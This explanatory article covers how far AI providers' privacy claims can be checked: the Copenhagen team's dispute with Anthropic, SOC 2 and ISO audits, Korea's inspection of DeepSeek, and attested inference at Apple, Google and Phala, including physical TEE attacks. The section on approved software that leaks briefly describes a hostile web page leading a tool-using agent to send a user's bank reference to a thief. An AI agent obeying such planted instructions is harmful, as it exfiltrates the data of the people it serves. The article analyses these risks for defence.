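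Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told *The New York Times* that his team's work matched the finding and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude, in a story republished by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) adds that the team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. He also said, in an interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), that Claude could access parts of his Google Drive and Slack.

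Mestre told CNN in October that the two results were "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not demonstrate that it had. He thought it more plausible that earlier science and human direction had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

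Anthropic told the *Times* that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It denied training on transcripts or giving the biology team access to them. It did not answer CNN's request for comment. Mestre decided to stop using Claude anyway, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

The resemblance is weak evidence of a leak. The agents were searching existing sequence data, and one of them said it could see the repeats "by eye", so another group could have found them independently. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the *Times* that many researchers knew about these systems. But the only support for Anthropic's denial is the company's word, and the denial's scope is unclear. Anthropic's published terms let it train on personal chats if the user agrees. The statement, as quoted, covers "any user transcripts" and does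 not specify a model.

Several kinds of evidence could help settle the matter:

- Dated drafts would show what the Copenhagen team knew and when, but not whether anyone at Anthropic had seen it.
- Mestre's account settings would show whether he had allowed training on his chats.
- Access logs would show whether Anthropic's biologists had opened his conversations, provided that the logs are complete.
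- An independent examiner could search the training data for the team's own wording. The team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons", a word that rarely appears beside "reverse transcriptase", the name of the enzyme family.
- Anthropic could repeat the search with a model that it had finished training before the team shared anything. If that model found the same repeats, the finding would not have required a leak.

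None of this is conclusive alone. An older model might fail because it is less capable. Outsiders could run a membership test on the drafts, but they could not establish its false-positive rate, and the team had not planted a training canary. The decisive records belong to Anthropic, so the dispute can end only if Anthropic opens them to someone both sides trust.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Companies usually answer such doubts with an audit report or a certificate. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, the rules and mechanisms that protect its systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria the firm uses. Every SOC 2 examination covers security, but the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

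For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed as of a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Type II is much better evidence because a company can write a sensible deletion rule and then fail to follow it.

In a SOC 2 audit, the company hires and pays the auditor, writes the description of the system and sets the system's boundary. It can exclude the controls of its suppliers, which might include an inference provider. Customers can usually read the full report only under a confidentiality agreement, and the public gets at most a short version called SOC 3. A SOC 2 badge on a website therefore doesn't show whether the auditor looked at privacy.

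Auditors also test samples. Suppose a provider fails to delete 2% of chats on time and the auditor checks 25 chats at random. The chance that all 25 were deleted on time is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. A larger sample would be more likely to catch scattered failures like these, but it wouldn't reveal a store of prompts that the company forgot to mention. Together AI's stolen prompts were in a similar separate store.

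### What ISO certificates cover

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are international standards for how an organisation manages risk. ISO 27001 covers information security and requires the organisation to assess its risks, choose controls and keep reviewing them. ISO 42001, published in December 2023, sets similar requirements for developing and using AI, including an assessment of how a system could affect people.

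An outside certification body audits the organisation, normally returns every year, and repeats the full audit every three years. The organisation pays for the audit and defines its scope, which can be a single product. The certificate states the scope, but customers rarely see the auditor's detailed findings.

These certificates are useful evidence that somebody is responsible for security and reviews it regularly, but they don't establish facts about a particular prompt. ISO 27001 sets no 30-day limit on chat storage, and an ISO 42001 auditor does not try to extract memorised text from a model. In the Copenhagen dispute, a SOC 2 Type II report could support Anthropic's claim about the biology team if the auditor had tested access to transcripts. It would provide little evidence about the training data unless the company had also included the selection of that data in the examination.

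### When a regulator inspects

Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can audit a company without being invited, and the company doesn't choose the scope. The authority can also demand information and obtain access to the company's premises and equipment.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission completed an inspection of DeepSeek in April 2025. It found that DeepSeek had sent the contents of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, without the users' consent. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano's services to improve security and the app's interface, and had stopped the transfers on April 10. The commission recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts deleted.

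The commission's inspection showed that a second company had received the prompts, and DeepSeek changed its practice as a result. A private auditor might have discovered the transfers but could not have published them against DeepSeek's wishes. However, the commission acted only after people had used the app, and it would have struggled to confirm that the prompts had been deleted from another company's servers in China. Regulators also have too few staff to inspect every AI provider, let alone recheck them after each software update.

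### How attested inference works

An audit describes the past, and software can change the next day. Attested inference lets the user's own device check the server before each session. It relies on a TEE, in which the processor encrypts the memory and keeps out the rest of the machine's software, including the operator's administrative tools. If the person in the running example asks about the bank reference, the check should go like this:

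1. The provider publishes the software that will handle prompts and enters its digest in a public log. A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a different digest. Nobody can remove or rewrite an entry in the log without detection.
2. A server loads the software into a TEE. The hardware calculates the digest of what it has loaded, which engineers call the measurement.
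3. The software creates a pair of encryption keys inside the TEE. Anyone may have the public key, but the private key, which can decrypt messages, never leaves.
4. The person's device sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs a statement containing that number, the measurement and the public key. The random number prevents a server from replaying an old statement.
5. The device checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the measurement is in the public log. If either check fails, it refuses to send the prompt.
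6. If both succeed, the device encrypts the prompt with the public key, so only the software in that TEE can read the bank reference.

Remote attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the program it is running. A programmer can then read that program's code to check whether it keeps prompts, instead of having to trust the company. Without a public log of program digests, a provider could show researchers a harmless program and run a different one for a few chosen users. A program that copies every prompt can be logged too, so somebody still has to inspect what the provider publishes.

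### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires the system to use personal data only to answer the user's request. Nobody but the user may see the data, including Apple's staff, and the system may not keep it after replying, even in debugging logs. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, describes the design as combining anonymous authorisation, hardware-backed attestation and public software records. An Apple device encrypts its request only for servers that can prove they run software listed in those records.

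The security company Trail of Bits reviewed Apple's published design shortly after its release. In *PCC* (2024), the company judged the design far better than many others but pointed out that Apple can keep its promise not to retain data only if it uses the system for inference and not for training.

In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia and Intel chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps control of the software and will publish all of it, in compiled form, for inspection. Researchers will also get access to live servers in a research mode. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every machine in the system. For the components that could do the most damage, it requires attestation rooted in chips from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or compromised vendor should not be able to defeat the check alone.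 Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a similar system in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that user data is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google". The system combines AMD processors, which provide the TEEs, with Google's AI chips in a hardened platform. Relays run by other companies hide the user's IP address, so an attacker inside the system would have difficulty identifying a particular user's requests.

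*Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) for the security company NCC Group, describes the chain of trust between the user's phone and the server. The phone has a built-in public key. The matching private key belongs to a Google service called Keystore, which decrypts for a server only if the server has a token from another Google service, Borg Prime. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The phone doesn't compare the server's measurement with a public log, so it relies on Google to have done the check.

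Google publishes digests of the programs it runs. But at launch, outside experts could not examine the attestation evidence, so outsiders could not confirm that Google was running those programs. Google planned to let experts examine the evidence in a later release.

Google paid for the NCC review, in which ten consultants spent 100 person-days, including 15 on the public summary. The scope excluded the AMD platform and the phone apps. The consultants lacked the permissions to check for themselves whether a crash could expose prompts, so they watched over a shared screen while Google made the programs crash. They could not feasibly verify Google's claim that only three programs handle raw user data.

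Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google has strongly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". The system therefore protects people well against a rogue administrator, but Google's phrase "including Google" goes further than its reviewers would endorse. The reviewers consider this gap unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip that runs the model could always build in a way to copy the data.

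In theory, cryptography could remove that power. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, and multi-party computation splits the work so no single company sees the whole. Anderson and colleagues note that these methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation.

### Phala and open models

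Smaller companies sell attested access to open models. Phala, for example, runs them in Intel TEEs with Nvidia GPUs and publishes the software that manages the TEEs. Customers can request the attestation and check it themselves, which Google's users could not do at launch. Developers can build such a service on OpenPCC, an open-source framework (InfoQ, 2025).

Phala also had the worst known failure of the three, the theft of prompts from a server in developer mode. A client that refused every unapproved configuration should have rejected that server. But the affected customers had connected through OpenRouter. A router has to read a request to forward it, so the encrypted connection ended at OpenRouter, which would have had to check the attestation itself. Attestation protects a prompt only between the program that checks the attestation and the TEE.

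### Attacks with physical access

Anyone who can open the server can attack the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and other institutions disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker inserts a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot, and records the encrypted data passing through.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness to how current TEEs encrypt memory. The encrypted value depends on three inputs,

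C = E(K, a, d),

where K is the encryption key, a is the memory address and d is the data. If the same data goes to the same address twice, the encrypted value is the same both times. The attacker can't read the data directly, but can see when it repeats. If a program writes one of two values depending on each bit of a secret key, the pattern of repeats reveals the key bit by bit.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) summarises how TEE.fail can use this method to extract the key with which an Intel machine certifies its attestations. The attacker can then sign a false statement for a server with no protection. The person's device would receive a genuine signature and an approved measurement, and would send the bank reference. The TEE.fail researchers also showed that an attacker could use stolen keys to bypass attestation on Nvidia's GPUs.

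A related attack, Battering RAM, also uses an interposer but makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location. The attacker can then reach protected data through the second address.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. That is a fair description of the specifications, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise that an operator cannot read prompts, because the operator has physical access to the machines. A fix would require new memory-encryption hardware, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for it as unrealistic as of 2026. Intel once sold a design for personal computers that encrypted the same data differently on every write, but discontinued it partly because it was slow.

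The risk depends on who can physically reach the machines. At Apple or Google, an attacker would have to get an interposer past the guards of a large data centre and into the right server. More people could install one at a small provider that rents its machines, and a seller on an open marketplace might keep the server at home. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) tries to verify which data centre a TEE is running in. Apple's hardware ledger has a similar purpose, because a key stolen from an unlisted machine would be rejected.

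### Trust in the chip maker

Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Anybody with such a secret could impersonate the chip it came from, even after AMD fixed the flaw that exposed it. Google's technical brief mentions AMD's TEE technology but not the processor generation, so it isn't clear whether the attack affects Private AI Compute.

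The manufacturer could also misuse its position. A commenter quoted by InfoQ objects that chip makers hold the keys and might share access, willingly or under compulsion. No known case involves an AI service, but a client cannot tell an honest signature from one that the manufacturer made for somebody else. Requiring a second vendor's signature, as Apple does for some components, reduces this risk. For the original PCC, Apple designs the chip, writes the software and runs the data centre, so the user depends on Apple at every step.

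### Approved software that leaks

Remote attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is free of mistakes. Anderson and colleagues found that a tool for investigating crashes gave Google's developers access to a program's error messages, including any private data in them. Google replied that it automatically removes such data, but it could not rule out bugs in the removal. An attestation would be valid even if there were such a bug.

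The reviewers also noticed that the system didn't pad messages to a standard size, so an eavesdropper could learn the length of each request and reply. The Whisper Leak attack uses these lengths, along with other information, to guess topics. The reviewers also found that the timing of traffic through the relays might reveal who had sent a request. Google replied that many people used the system at once, which created too much noise to match requests to users.

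Tools create a larger gap because they may contact servers outside the TEE, and Apple's newer cloud models are meant for tasks in which an agent uses tools. If a hostile web page got such an agent to open an address containing the bank reference, the thief would receive the number even if every program were running exactly as published. Google blocks data from leaving its system by default through channels such as logs and crash reports, but a tool call is a permitted way for data to leave. Attestation also places no limit on how long an outside server, such as a search company's, keeps what it receives. The developer can at least build egress control into the attested software, so that the client can verify that the limits are in place.

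### The cost in speed

Attested inference is fast enough for commercial use. In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100, engineers at Phala, which sells the technology, measured a performance loss of less than 7% for typical language-model requests, and almost none for large models and long texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data moving between the processor and the GPU, which matters less when the GPU has more work to do. A service spread over many servers may have other overhead, such as from the relays and repeated checks that Google uses.

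Operating the service is probably the greater difficulty. Engineers can't look at a failing request, and abuse monitoring has to run inside the protected system or work without seeing the text. A provider also has to publish each new version before using it, which exposes its software to competitors.

### Checking a vendor's claims

The best available check differs from claim to claim, and a strong result for one is no evidence for another.

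| Claim | Best available check | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| "Your data is encrypted" | Test the connection, ask who holds the keys to stored data, and read a SOC 2 Type II report that covers them | How the provider uses its keys, since it normally has to decrypt a prompt to run the model |
| "We don't train on your data" | Plant random training canaries in advance, or have an independent examiner search the training data | That the records are complete, since a canary that goes undetected proves little |
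| "We delete it after 30 days" | A Type II audit that tests deletion, or a regulator's inspection | Backups, copies under a legal exception, and anything a model has learned, since weights alone can't prove deletion |
| "Zero data retention" | Read which features the contract covers, and send canary credentials over several months, as Dragos did | Copies that nobody uses, and every other company on the route |
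| "The operator can't read your prompts" | A client that checks attestation against a public log, with published code and an outside review | The chip maker, people with physical access, undiscovered bugs, and the servers that tools contact |
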